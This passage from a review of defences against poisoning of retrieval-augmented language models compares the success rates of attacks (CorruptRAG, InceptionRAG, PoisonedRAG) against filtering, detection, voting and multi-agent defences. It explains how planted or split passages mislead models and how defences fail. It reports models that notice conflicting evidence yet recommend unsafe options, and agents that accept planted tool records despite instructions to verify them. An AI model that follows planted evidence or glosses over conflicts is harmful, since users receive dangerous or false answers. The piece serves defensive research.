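| CorruptRAG | 65% / 49% / 60% | 35% / 29% / 32% | 48% / 34% / 29% |
| AuthChain | 58% / 63% / 33% | 13% / 26% / 12% | 41% / 32% / 21% |
| PoisonedRAG | 34% / 33% / 14% | 15% / 11% / 7% | 25% / 27% / 18% |

Isolation roughly halved the success rate of Logic Hijacking, but the attack still succeeded 43% of the time, which is high given that a vote should limit the effect of a single passage. Across five attacks, including direct injection, AstuteRAG let fewer attacks through than isolation in 10 of 15 comparisons. On MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG succeeded slightly more often with isolation than without it. The difference was four questions in 100 and could be chance, but isolation can help a weak planted passage, because the model reads it without other passages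 that could contradict it.

Zhao and colleagues give no settings for their isolation defence and don't report its clean accuracy. They also don't explain why one passage out of five so often determines the model's answer.

### How one passage can win a vote

The likely reason is that most of the other passages produce no vote. Suppose the system fetches five passages for the mountain question, one of them planted. If the four benign passages are all about mountaineering, the model abstains on each of them, and Fuji wins by one vote to none. If one benign passage names Everest, the result is a tie. Everest wins only if at least two benign passages name it. The corruption rate is 20% in all three cases.

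RobustRAG's keyword method has another problem with so few passages. Its current settings require five honest answers to remove a word added by one planted passage, and only four benign passages remain. Xiang and colleagues ran their tests with ten passages.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose each of the four benign passages has the same chance p of producing the right answer, independently of the others, and otherwise produces an abstention. If the planted passage always gets its vote and a coin toss settles ties, then:

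attack success = (1 − p)⁴ + ½ × 4p(1 − p)³

| Chance that a benign passage gives the right answer | Attack success, five passages |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 25% | 53% |

Low values of p are realistic. When Shen and colleagues fetched 50 passages for each RealtimeQA question, only 26% of the passages contained the right answer. Real systems can do better or worse than this model predicts. A language model's memory may settle ties in favour of the right answer, but a language model that reads each passage alone may also draw a wrong answer from a benign passage.

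In the same model, increasing the number of benign passages from four to nine, with p still at 25%, lowers attack success from 53% to 19%. This holds only if the extra passages contain the answer as often as the first ones. On NQ, usually only one passage contains the answer, so the extra passages mostly add abstentions.

### InceptionRAG: two passages that look harmless apart

Isolation should do better against attacks that work only when the model reads their passages together, such as InceptionRAG, in which Zhang and colleagues split the false claim between passages. Splitting the claim violates the assumption behind most filters and detectors that each poisoned passage is harmful by itself.

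These tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash, with two planted passages among ten. The five defences include the consistent-set method from ReliabilityRAG. The cells again give attack success on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% / 76% / 51% | 88% / 90% / 83% |
| RAGDefender | 1% / 13% / 7% | 29% / 24% / 42% |
| FilterRAG | 3% / 12% / 37% | 41% / 15% / 57% |
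| RAGForensics | 9% / 13% / 8% | 48% / 51% / 54% |
| Consistent set | 20% / 65% / 50% | 57% / 79% / 76% |
| Attention-Variance Filter | 17% / 49% / 37% | 72% / 75% / 60% |

RAGDefender did best on NQ and MS-MARCO. It looks for passages that resemble one another, and the two planted passages probably do, because both repeat the question. RAGForensics asks a model about each passage separately, which helps an attack whose two passages each look harmless. The Attention-Variance Filter did worst on NQ, probably because the attack spread its influence over two passages instead of concentrating it in one.

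Zhang and colleagues tested several of these defences in forms their designers did not intend. RAGForensics normally starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported, but here it had to judge passages before any answer had been generated. The attention filter needs attention weights, which Gemini doesn't expose, and they don't say which model supplied them.

The InceptionRAG test may have left out the most useful step of the consistent-set defence. In ReliabilityRAG, the defence drops any passage that leads to an abstention. When a claim is split across two passages, neither answers the question alone, so this step should usually remove both. The version in the InceptionRAG test looks for contradictions among the retrieved passages themselves, so two passages that contradict nothing would pass.

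When InceptionRAG's designers had the model answer from each passage separately and took a majority vote, the attack succeeded less often with every model and dataset they tried. Accuracy on HotpotQA without an attack also dropped markedly, because the model could no longer combine passages. Both the attack and ordinary questions that need two passages depend on that.

InceptionRAG also had an advantage over PoisonedRAG because it tuned its passages by querying the target system and, when a defence blocked an attack, tried other wordings against that defence. Without the tuned wording, the split claim succeeded on 42%, 66% and 40% of questions in the undefended system, far below the rates in the table. The difference between the two attack columns therefore doesn't show how much the splitting contributes, and the table is better for comparing defences against one attack than for comparing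 the two attacks.

The attack also worked better on more capable models. On NQ it succeeded on 88% of questions with Gemini and 46% with Llama 2 7B, probably because the smaller model often failed to make the inference. A defence can therefore look more effective against this kind of attack when tested on small models than it would be on current ones.

### Why results from separate papers don't form a ranking

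Zhurekbay et al. and Zhao et al. both tested CorruptRAG on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same retriever, five fetched passages and one planted. Their results should therefore be similar, but only one of the figures is close.

| Llama 3.1 8B, one planted passage in five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, no defence, Zhurekbay and colleagues | 66% | 74% | 75% |
| CorruptRAG, no defence, Zhao and colleagues | 65% | 49% | 60% |
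| CorruptRAG, isolation, Zhurekbay and colleagues | 18% | 40% | 18% |
| CorruptRAG, isolation, Zhao and colleagues | 48% | 34% | 29% |

On NQ, the two studies' attack success rates differ by one point without a defence and by 30 points with isolation. The most likely cause is how each group built its isolation defence, but the studies also differed in other ways. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly, while Zhao and colleagues kept all 100, of which it answered 66 correctly on NQ. Zhurekbay and colleagues searched replies for the target answer, so a reply that mentioned and rejected it still counted as a success. Zhao and colleagues had a model judge whether the reply adopted the target answer. They also ran a compressed version of Llama.

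These choices affect attack success rates even without a defence. A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 56%, 55% and 47% of questions in the DenialRAG test and on 34%, 33% and 14% in the Logic Hijacking test. A ranking of defences by their published figures would therefore partly reflect differences in scoring rules and question sets.

The ranking of the defences can also reverse with the number of planted passages. RobustRAG did best against a single planted passage in the DenialRAG test, but RAGDefender did far better than RobustRAG when Kim and colleagues made planted passages the majority.

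Detection has been tested much less against the same attacks. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the 2025 RAG security benchmark, found that a perplexity check barely lowered PoisonedRAG's success, while RobustRAG halved it. Perplexity checks are an early kind of detection, and the result doesn't carry over to detectors that use attention or activations. None of the four experiments from 2026 included an activation-based detector such as RevPRAG, and only the InceptionRAG test included the attention filter.

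### Few tests use an attacker who knows the defence

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and classifies them by what each one measured. The papers cover privacy and copyright as well as poisoning. Most tested their defences on general question-answering datasets against attacks that did not adapt to the defence. In the group that includes poisoning defences, about 95% of papers reported a net improvement, a rate that is easier to achieve when attacks do not adapt.

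The survey's own experiment shows that a fixed test can mislead, although it concerns leaked data instead of poisoning. A filter against copying documents word for word eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who adapted over three queries still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues also warn against pooling scores from studies that measure different events.

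Only one of the four common tests, InceptionRAG's, adjusted its passages while a defence was running. The other three used attacks that make a defence's assumptions less likely to hold but weren't tuned against it, so their figures are closer to a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. RobustRAG's certificate is an exception because it holds against any attacker within its limits, but only when RobustRAG runs as Xiang and colleagues designed it.

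### Requirements and costs by family

The table lists what each family of defences needs to work. The model-call counts are for one answer from ten passages and include the call that generates the answer. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they indicate how much a defence can reduce accuracy but not which one reduces it least.

| Family and example | Poisoned passages must | Benign passages must | What breaks it | Access needed | Model calls | Effect on clean accuracy |
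|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by similarity (RAGDefender) | Resemble one another | Resemble one another less | One planted passage, or honest near-copies | The passages and an embedding model | 1 | Loss of 0 to 2% on NQ |
| Filtering by the model's knowledge (TrustRAG, both stages) | Contradict what the model knows, or form a cluster | Fit what the model knows, or agree with each other | Poison framed as an update, or questions the model can't answer unaided | Any model, plus an embedding model | 3 | Gain of 2 to 11 points on questions the model often knew |
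| Detection by attention (Attention-Variance Filter) | Draw an unusual share of attention | Include at least two that state the right answer | Influence spread over several passages, or one honest passage with the answer | The model's weights, or an open stand-in | 1 or 2 | Loss of 4 to 6 points |
| Detection by activations (RevPRAG) | Leave a pattern like that of known attacks | Lead to answers that resemble the clean examples | A new style of attack, or possibly a genuine update | The model's internals and labelled attacks | 1 | Flags up to 7.5% of correct answers |
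| Isolation by counting (RobustRAG) | Be fewer than the useful benign ones | Answer the question one at a time | Few usable answers, or questions that need two passages | Any model for keywords; token probabilities for decoding | 11 for keywords | From a gain of 5 points to a loss of 17, or more on HotpotQA |
| Isolation by consistency (ReliabilityRAG) | Visibly contradict the benign ones, and be fewer or rank lower | Agree with one another | A larger set of planted passages that agree, or a tie with poison ranked first | Any model and a contradiction checker | 11 | From a gain of 6 points to a loss of 11 |

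## When a model identifies poison and still follows it

*Cordon-MAS* makes the broadest criticism of post-retrieval defences. It argues that filtering, detection and isolation all assume that a system which can identify poisoned evidence will avoid acting on it, and that the monitoring-control gap makes this assumption false. The same group provides the most direct evidence for the gap in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which followed models through conversations as poisoned documents accumulated and compared what the models noticed with what they recommended.

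When a model identifies poison and still follows it, this could mean that noticing poison doesn't guarantee a safe answer, or that noticing makes no difference at all. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, each with a poisoned passage. It notes a conflict on 60 and still gives the attacker's target answer on 12 of those (20%). It notes nothing on the other 40 and gives the target answer on 24 (60%).

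difference = P(target answer | conflict noted) − P(target answer | nothing noted) = 20% − 60% = −40 points

This model sometimes failed to act on conflicts it noted, following poison in 12 such cases. But it was much less likely to follow poison when it noted a conflict. Only a near-zero difference in risk would support the stronger claim that noticing is irrelevant.

### What happens to an identified passage

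A model can't follow a flagged passage if the system deletes it before the model writes its final answer, as RAGDefender, TrustRAG's clustering stage and the Attention-Variance Filter do. These defences can flag the wrong passages or too few, but those are failures to identify poison. The criticism in *Cordon-MAS* therefore doesn't apply to them, at least within a single prompt.

The assumption that a model won't use a claim it recognises as poisoned matters most when the passage stays in the prompt with a warning. TrustRAG's conflict-resolution stage depends on this assumption, since the model has to leave suspect claims out of its summary. Tests of that stage in isolation don't show how often the model recognised the planted claim and used it anyway, so they can't distinguish this monitoring-control gap from a failure to notice the claim.

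When a detector such as RevPRAG flags only the finished answer, software can withhold every flagged answer, and then it doesn't matter that a model can identify poison and still follow it. If the system instead shows the answer with a warning, the user has to resist the false claim and may believe it despite the warning.

RobustRAG's vote doesn't depend on identifying poison, but its final call can still receive conflicting answers. In one example from *Cordon-MAS*, the attacker wanted the system to say that tracheids, which carry water in plants, belong to the phloem. The undefended system correctly answered xylem. A version of RobustRAG reported that its groups of passages disagreed and left the question open, so it avoided the false answer but didn't give the user the correct one.

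The hardest case is a chat assistant that keeps fetched documents for later turns. Deleting a passage from one prompt achieves little if the document store adds it to the next one. Even if the store drops it too, the assistant's earlier replies, which stay in the conversation, may repeat the false claim.

### Six conversations of four questions

Yu and colleagues designed their test around that last case. They wrote six conversations about risky decisions, each with four user questions. In one, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. The user then points out that some sources call high doses safe while others warn of kidney damage, asks which are right, and finally asks what daily dose the model recommends. Another conversation ends with the user asking whether to move all retirement savings into cryptocurrency, and another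 with the user asking whether to switch off detailed security logging.

Before each reply, the system fetched five documents and added them to a store of up to twelve, all of which went into the prompt. The collection held 2,000 Wikipedia documents from HotpotQA. The researchers put a false statement at the start of 30% of them. The statement either cited invented authorities or denied that the relevant risk existed. Six schedules controlled when poisoned documents could appear, such as only in the first two turns or only in the last two. With two kinds of false statement and three repetitions, each model went through 216 conversations.

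A small language model, Qwen2.5 3B, rated every reply from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe), and a rating of 2 or 3 counted as dangerous. The third reply counted as acknowledging a conflict if it contained certain keywords, such as "however".

| Model | Third reply acknowledges a conflict | Third reply dangerous | Final reply dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 94% | 67% |
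| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 73% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 53% | 18% |

When three of these models answered single questions with about the same share of poison, the judge rated at most 15% of replies as dangerous. Yu and colleagues conclude that single-question tests miss most of the risk.

Qwen2.5 7B acknowledged conflicts most often and had the most dangerous replies, while Mistral was lowest on both. Comparing models is not very informative because they differ in many other ways, so it is better to compare conversations with the same model. When the third reply had acknowledged a conflict, final replies were between 9 points less dangerous (Llama) and 6 points more dangerous (both Qwen models) than when it had not. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero, and the tests could rule out an effect of more than 15 points either way.

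In the typical failure, which Yu and colleagues call pseudo-reconciliation, the reply notes that the evidence conflicts and then recommends the unsafe option. Among replies that acknowledged the conflict, an automated judge identified this failure in 35% of Mistral's, 47% of Llama's and 57% of the smallest Qwen model's.

### The effect of prompts and model size

Yu and colleagues then changed the instructions for the last two turns. One prompt told the model to express uncertainty when the evidence conflicted. Another told it to list the contradictions and weigh the sources before answering. The table also gives human ratings of 25 final replies for each combination.

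| Model | Prompt | Acknowledges a conflict | Final reply dangerous, automated judge | Final reply dangerous, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 51% | 67% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Express uncertainty | 87% | 35% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reconcile first | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | Standard | 12% | 18% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Reconcile first | 97% | 57% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 24% | 39% | 11% |
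| Llama 3 8B | Express uncertainty | 92% | 47% | 13% |

Every prompt in the table sharply increased acknowledgement, but the replies did not consistently become safer. Giving Qwen2.5 7B permission to be uncertain roughly halved its danger rate by either measure, without making it refuse more often. All four alternative prompts raised Llama's danger rate, according to the automated judge. Mistral's increase from 18% to 57% disappeared when people rated the replies, so the judge was probably wrong.

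The danger rate for final replies rose with the size of the Qwen model, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 67% at 7 billion, 87% at 14 billion and 94% at 32 billion, while the acknowledgement rate stayed between 43% and 51%. At 32 billion parameters, the uncertainty prompt raised the acknowledgement rate from 43% to 92% but lowered the danger rate only from 94% to 87%.

Part of this trend comes from a change of judge. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the largest model's replies, and it rated 55% of a common sample as dangerous, compared with 41% for the 3-billion-parameter judge. When people rated 25 replies from each model size, the rates of dangerous replies were 18%, 15%, 22% and 24% from smallest to largest, an overall rise of one or two replies.

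### How much the conversations prove

The main weakness of Yu and colleagues' study is its automated judging. They measured agreement between the judges and people with Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two small judges scored 0.12 and 0.14, and a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 0.38, while two people rating the same replies scored 0.66. In a sample of 194 replies, people rated 13% dangerous and the smallest judge rated 41% dangerous. Yu and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative diagnosis and treat the automated rates as upper bounds.

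The judges also tended to err in one direction, marking a reply as dangerous when it discussed a risk without endorsing it. A reply that acknowledges conflicting evidence is likely to discuss risks, so this bias could hide a real benefit of noticing the conflict.

In human ratings of 50 conversations per model, the rate of dangerous replies differed by no more than about 2 percentage points between replies that acknowledged a conflict and those that didn't. But some of the human figures are impossible as simple counts. Mistral acknowledged a conflict in 8% of 50 conversations, which is four, so the share of those that ended dangerously could be 0% or 25% but not the reported 6.3%. Two human samples for Qwen2.5 7B also disagree. In one, 14% of the conversations that acknowledged a conflict ended in a dangerous recommendation, and in the other, 7 of 13 did, or 54%. For the 32-billion-parameter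 model, people rated 24% of 25 replies as dangerous, which is six, yet the same results list ten dangerous replies among those that acknowledged a conflict. Unless the researchers weighted the figures in some way they don't describe, the human ratings are unreliable evidence that acknowledging a conflict isn't linked to safer replies, or that the problem worsens with model size.

The keyword measure is also weak. The word "however" accounts for 41% to 68% of the acknowledgements, depending on the model, and a reply can contain it without mentioning any conflict between sources. In every conversation, the user's third question states that the sources contradict each other, so a reply that mentions the contradiction may only be repeating the question. A model can also register a conflict without writing about it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized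 models two incompatible roles at once. The models acknowledged the incompatibility 72% of the time when asked directly, but stated it in only 22% of their ordinary answers. Those conflicts were between instructions, not documents, but the result suggests that written acknowledgements undercount the conflicts a model can recognise.

It is also unclear how much of the danger came from the poison, because Yu and colleagues ran no conversations with only clean documents. In a separate single-question test with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the judge rated 55% of replies as dangerous when the collection was clean and 49% to 55% when 10% to 40% of it was poisoned. They also tried a storage policy that used the true labels to remove poisoned documents, which no real operator could do. For Qwen2.5 7B, this policy lowered the danger rate in the conversations only from 67% to 56%.

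The remaining danger might come from the user's leading questions, the model's own tendencies, false claims in its earlier replies or the judge. The schedules don't help to separate these causes. For Qwen2.5 7B, 86% to 100% of third replies counted as dangerous under every schedule. Yu and colleagues infer that an attacker needs only one well-timed document, but the figures would be the same if the poison mattered little.

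Yu and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict, from Qwen2.5 7B's activations during the third turn, whether its final reply would be dangerous. The classifier was 64.5% accurate, where 50% is chance. The model's attention to words such as "conflicting" was also two to four times as high when its replies were dangerous as when they were safe. Yu and colleagues infer that the model represents the danger but fails to act on it. Both findings are correlations, and an accuracy of 64.5% on 200 cases leaves most of the outcome unexplained.

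With the standard prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave at most one dangerous final reply in 216 conversations. Prompting them to reconcile contradictions first raised the rate of dangerous replies to 7% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-4o-mini, according to the same unreliable judge. The study shows that a reply can acknowledge a conflict and still recommend the unsafe option. It doesn't show that noticing the conflict makes no difference, and it gives little reason to expect high danger rates from stronger models in normal use.

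### Telling a model to look for contradictions

The experiment in *Cordon-MAS* is closer to ordinary retrieval poisoning, because it uses single questions and measures whether the answer endorses the attacker's claim. It adds instructions to an otherwise undefended system. CoT-Detect tells the model to check the passages for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know" if it finds a conflict. Danger Evaluator uses two calls. The first classifies the whole set of passages as dangerous or safe, and the second answers from the passages if they were classified as safe and from the model's own knowledge otherwise.

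The tests used DeepSeek-Chat and the Confundo attack on 50 questions each from SciFact and NQ.

| Defence | Attack success, SciFact | Attack success, NQ | Mean | "I don't know" replies under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 14% | 34% | 0% |
| CoT-Detect | 40% | 8% | 24% | 82% |
| Danger Evaluator | 14% | 6% | 10% | 36% |

*Cordon-MAS* presents the 24% endorsement rate as proof that a model can identify poison and still follow it, because the model endorsed poison even though its written reasoning had detected contradictions. But neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many of the 24 endorsing replies had noted a contradiction. The model may have missed the conflict in some of them, so 24% is an upper bound on how often it noticed a contradiction and still endorsed the poison.

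The 82% figure is harder to explain. The two rates add up to 106%, so if they cover the same 100 questions, at least six replies were counted both as "I don't know" and as an endorsement. This could happen if a reply admitted uncertainty but added that some studies support the false claim, because the judge's instructions count hedged support as endorsement. A search for "I don't know" might also have matched text in the model's reasoning. The appendix repeats the figure without explaining it.

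If the 82% figure is roughly right, it weakens the case for a gap between identifying poison and resisting it, because a model that replies "I don't know" to four in five attacked questions is mostly acting on what it detected. However, users then get no answer, even when benign passages contain one.

The improvement from CoT-Detect is also small compared with the variation in the baseline. On SciFact, attack success fell from 54% to 40%, or seven questions. Elsewhere in the same paper, attack success against the undefended system, with the same model and dataset, was 62% in one experiment and 43% in another. Danger Evaluator reduced attack success to 14%, well below that range.

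Danger Evaluator probably does better because it separates judging from answering. The paper doesn't specify whether the second call includes the passages after a "dangerous" verdict. If it omits them, the defence works by deletion, and the 10% that remains comes mostly from sets the first call wrongly judged safe. Because the verdict covers the whole set, one poisoned passage would then remove all the benign ones too.

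### Reading a passage without being influenced by it

*Cordon-MAS* also offers a theoretical reason why no prompt can close the gap, which it calls attention contamination. The argument has three steps:

1. To decide whether a token is suspicious, the model has to compute attention weights that involve it.
2. Those weights mix the token's content into the model's representation of the text that follows.
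3. Each layer passes its result on to the next, so the mixture spreads through the rest of the calculation.

The conclusion is that a model can't inspect text without attending to it, and can't attend to it without being influenced. The mathematics supports the part about attention. A model turns relevance scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens the model can attend to

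An exponential is always greater than zero, so every attention weight is too. An instruction in the prompt can change the scores, but it can't make a weight exactly zero. Only changing the attention mask or removing the text can do that.

This argument shows that a planted passage isn't guaranteed to have zero influence, but not that its influence is large. A model also uses softmax to turn the scores of possible next words into probabilities. Suppose "Everest" has a score of 8, "Fuji" has a score of 3, and no other word comes close. The probability of "Everest" is then 99.3%. If the planted passage raises the score of "Fuji" by 1, the probability of "Everest" falls to 98.2%, and it is still the likeliest word. The passage has to raise the score by more than 5 before "Fuji" becomes likelier. Whether an attack does that has to be tested by experiment.

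A poisoned passage can also influence a reply that doesn't follow it. A reply warning the user that one passage wrongly names Mount Fuji depends on that passage as much as a reply that repeats the error.

The argument applies only to text in the same prompt. If one call judges a passage and the system deletes it before another call writes the answer, the second call cannot read it. *Cordon-MAS* uses this principle to keep retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. By the same reasoning, the model that reads the passages first can still be influenced by them.

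The paper presents the argument as an informal observation, not a theorem, and supports it with the measured gap between 24% and zero. Some routes of influence may be weak, since in a test by Dekel and colleagues, blocking attention between passages only slightly raised the probability of a correct first token.

### Instructions that do change the answer

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more structured instruction gives the model better control. Their five-step prompt, Context-Driven Decomposition, asks the model to state the answer the retrieved text implies, state the answer it would give from its own knowledge, and compare the two. If they conflict, the model identifies the claim responsible and checks it against established facts. It then gives a final answer.

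The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash corrupt the text supplied with 2,250 questions from HotpotQA, NQ and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, then answer the questions. The table shows accuracy for each kind of corruption. The conflict warning is a plain instruction to use the text but override it where it contradicts established facts.

| Prompt | Swapped name | Logical contradiction | Shifted date | Distracting evidence | Mean |
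|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 58% | 56% | 69% | 69% | 63.0% |
| Conflict warning | 79% | 75% | 70% | 69% | 73.5% |
| Context-Driven Decomposition | 88% | 83% | 71% | 70% | 78.1% |

The plain warning accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Both prompts helped when the false claim was a single statement the model could isolate, but neither helped much with shifted dates or distracting evidence. Without the step that isolates the claim, accuracy fell to 65.1%, barely above standard RAG, even though the model still compared the two answers. Noticing a conflict was not enough by itself, but it usually was when the model also identified the claim responsible.

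The gain has a high price. On uncorrupted text, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. If r is the share of questions under attack, the overall accuracy of each system is:

standard RAG = 84.9 − 21.9 × r

Context-Driven Decomposition = 67.2 + 10.9 × r

The longer prompt helps overall only if more than 54% of all questions are under attack (r > 0.54), and few operators face attacks that often.

The corrupted text was also milder than a real attack. Gemini answered only 44.7% of these questions correctly with no text, so even the corrupted text helped it more often than not. A harsher test supplied a common misconception as the only evidence for each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people often get wrong. Standard RAG answered 15% correctly and Context-Driven Decomposition 62%.

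Chen and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning controls the answer by inserting a sentence into it stating that no conflict exists and that the model will trust the text completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78% to 28%. Accuracy on three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) fell by at most 7% of its original value, and in two cases rose slightly. Gemini's answers therefore followed the written reasoning about the conflict, whether right or wrong, although the inserted sentence is partly an instruction and might have worked as one. Claude's answers hardly depended on the inserted sentence, so stated awareness and action were separate here too, but in a way that protected the user.

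Claude had less room to improve with the prompt because its accuracy on the corrupted text was already 76% to 79% with standard RAG. The decomposition added 2 to 5 points, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether this gain was statistically significant.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found a similar contrast between vague and explicit information. They studied genuine documents that had gone out of date, such as withdrawn medical guidance, which can mislead a model without any attacker. For 50 facts that had changed, they gave models the old document and a choice of two answers. Varying only the date on which the question was set changed the answers modestly. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. Smaller models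 improved less.

They also tested cause and effect directly by copying the model's internal state for the valid date into the prompt with the later date. Most of the preference for the old answer carried over. Copying the state for a date that hadn't changed did almost nothing. In these large models, information about whether evidence applies can clearly control the answer. The test is easy in one respect, because a model that rejects the old answer has only one other option.

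### Agents and newer models

Tests on agents, which call tools and reason from the results, give the clearest examples of models that accept an instruction to be careful and then ignore it. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false records in a graph database that describes a company's software. One record described a nonexistent function that supposedly cleaned user input to prevent a common attack on databases. Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, queried the database and then had to say whether the software was protected. The models accepted the false record in all 269 completed trials.

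Telling the models in the system prompt to verify every tool result, or to treat outside data as compromised, had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and accepted the data anyway. This resembles the monitoring-control gap, but the models had not recognised the poison. They had only one database and nothing to check it against, so they had no sign that the record was false.

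In a follow-up, an agent that also searched the company's work records found no trace of the new function, but dismissed this because such records are often incomplete. Clearer evidence had more effect. When a second tool showed that the function was missing from the source code, two of the three models tested never simply accepted the record describing it, and the third did so in two of eight trials. Most replies pointed out the contradiction.

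Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also asked the models to reconsider their answers. A general request to look for unreliable data was useless, because each model doubted clean records exactly as often as false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 doubted both 100% of the time. Naming the suspect record and suggesting that an attacker had planted it led three models to reject it in 97% to 100% of trials. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues don't report how often the same question would lead a model to reject a genuine record, and an operator who could name the suspect record would already have identified the poison.

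The wording of the user's question mattered almost as much as the defences. When the researchers asked for a general security analysis instead of a yes or no, acceptance of the false record fell to between 3% and 55% across three models. An attack rate measured with one kind of question may therefore be very different with another.

Newer models differ in how they respond to suspect evidence. In Cui and Liu's tests, GPT-5-mini declined to answer most attacked questions, whereas in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 usually followed a single CorruptRAG passage. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on medical questions it could answer correctly unaided, and one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 answers.

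Those GPT-5.5 results show that strong knowledge doesn't protect a model from a passage that contradicts it, but neither group recorded whether the model noticed the contradiction. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these tests, though no longer the newest available. To measure how often a model of its generation recognises poison and still follows it, a test would need to record, for each question, whether the model recognised the false passage and what it then answered, with clean questions for comparison.

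## Keeping retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer

*Cordon-MAS* splits the work between four model calls, so that the call that writes the answer never receives the retrieved passages:

1. The extractor reads the passages and turns them into short claims. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes an entity (Coltsfoot), a relation (supports) and an object (sleep), plus a note of the source document.
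2. The auditor receives only the claims. It scores each one and rejects the risky ones.
3. The gate reads the approved claims and decides whether they can answer the question, are too thin, or conflict.
4. The synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims alone, with an instruction not to use its own knowledge.

The synthesiser never sees claims that the audit rejects, so it cannot follow them. But the extractor is instructed to copy assertions word for word where possible, so if the audit approves a planted claim, some of the attacker's wording reaches the final prompt. The defence therefore depends on how well the audit catches planted claims.

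### How the audit scores a claim

The score combines two measures:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Support is the share of claims about the same entity in other documents that agree with the claim being audited. Influence is how much the answer's meaning changes when the system leaves the claim out. The audit rejects claims with a risk above 0.65, approves those at 0.45 or below, and withholds the rest as uncertain.

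Suppose the search for the mountain question returns six passages that name Everest, one planted passage that names Fuji and three that discuss mountaineering. The table gives scores for the planted claim, one of the honest claims, and an honest claim from a different search in which only one passage answers the question. The influence values are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Support | Influence | Risk | Verdict |
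|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuji, from the one planted passage | 0 of 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.80 | Rejected |
| Everest, from one of six passages | 5 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 × (1 − 0.83) = 0.01 | Approved |
| Everest, from the only passage that answers | None | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.80 | Rejected |

The last claim is true, but it gets the same score as the planted one. A true claim from a single source passes only if it barely affects the answer, and even then the gate may reject it. The published gate prompt instructs the model to call the evidence insufficient if it all comes from one document. The paper also describes a later version that does this only when confidence in the claim is low.

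The rule for agreement causes a different problem with figures. It treats two claims as agreeing if their entities and relations match and their objects share more than half of their words. If an honest document gives a travel limit of "£80 per night in London" and a planted one gives "£60 per night in London", the objects share four of their six distinct words, so the rule counts the honest claim as support for the planted one.

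It is also unclear how closely the tests followed the formula. The audit prompt has the model report a claim's support, any suspicious patterns and a risk rating, but not the claim's influence. The prompt also has a slot for "clean reference claims", although, according to the paper, the defence has no labels showing which documents are clean. If the tests filled that slot from documents known to be clean, the audit used information that no operator would have.

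### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer answers

In the main test, which used DeepSeek-Chat, the Confundo attack described earlier succeeded on 5 of 241 questions (2.1%), compared with 27.5% for the undefended system. With GPT-4o or Qwen2.5 32B in all four roles, it succeeded on 0% to 6% of questions from SciFact and NQ.

The extractor drew claims from only 28% of the planted passages that the system retrieved, so much of the poisoned text never reached the audit. Some of these omissions are intended, since the extractor should ignore text that doesn't bear on the question. But *Cordon-MAS* acknowledges that others may be extraction failures, and that a better extractor could let more attacks through.

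Without an attack, the defended system answered 60% of questions and declined the rest. It answered the lowest share on HotpotQA (40%), because the extractor handles each document separately and can't combine information from two of them. The next table covers the three datasets for which the paper also reports whether the answers were correct. Multiplying the first two columns gives the third.

| Dataset | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall | Correct overall, no defence |
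|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74% | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| NQ | 50% | 78% | 39% | 66% |
| MS-MARCO | 79% | 81% | 64% | 67% |

*Cordon-MAS* reports overall figures of about 49% with the defence and 53% without it. The 49% is an answer rate from five datasets multiplied by a correctness rate from three, and the 53% doesn't match the detailed results. On the three datasets in the table, the averages are 56% with the defence and 60% without it. The defence raises the figure by 18 points on SciFact but lowers it by 27 on NQ, where the undefended model could already answer many of the questions without retrieval.

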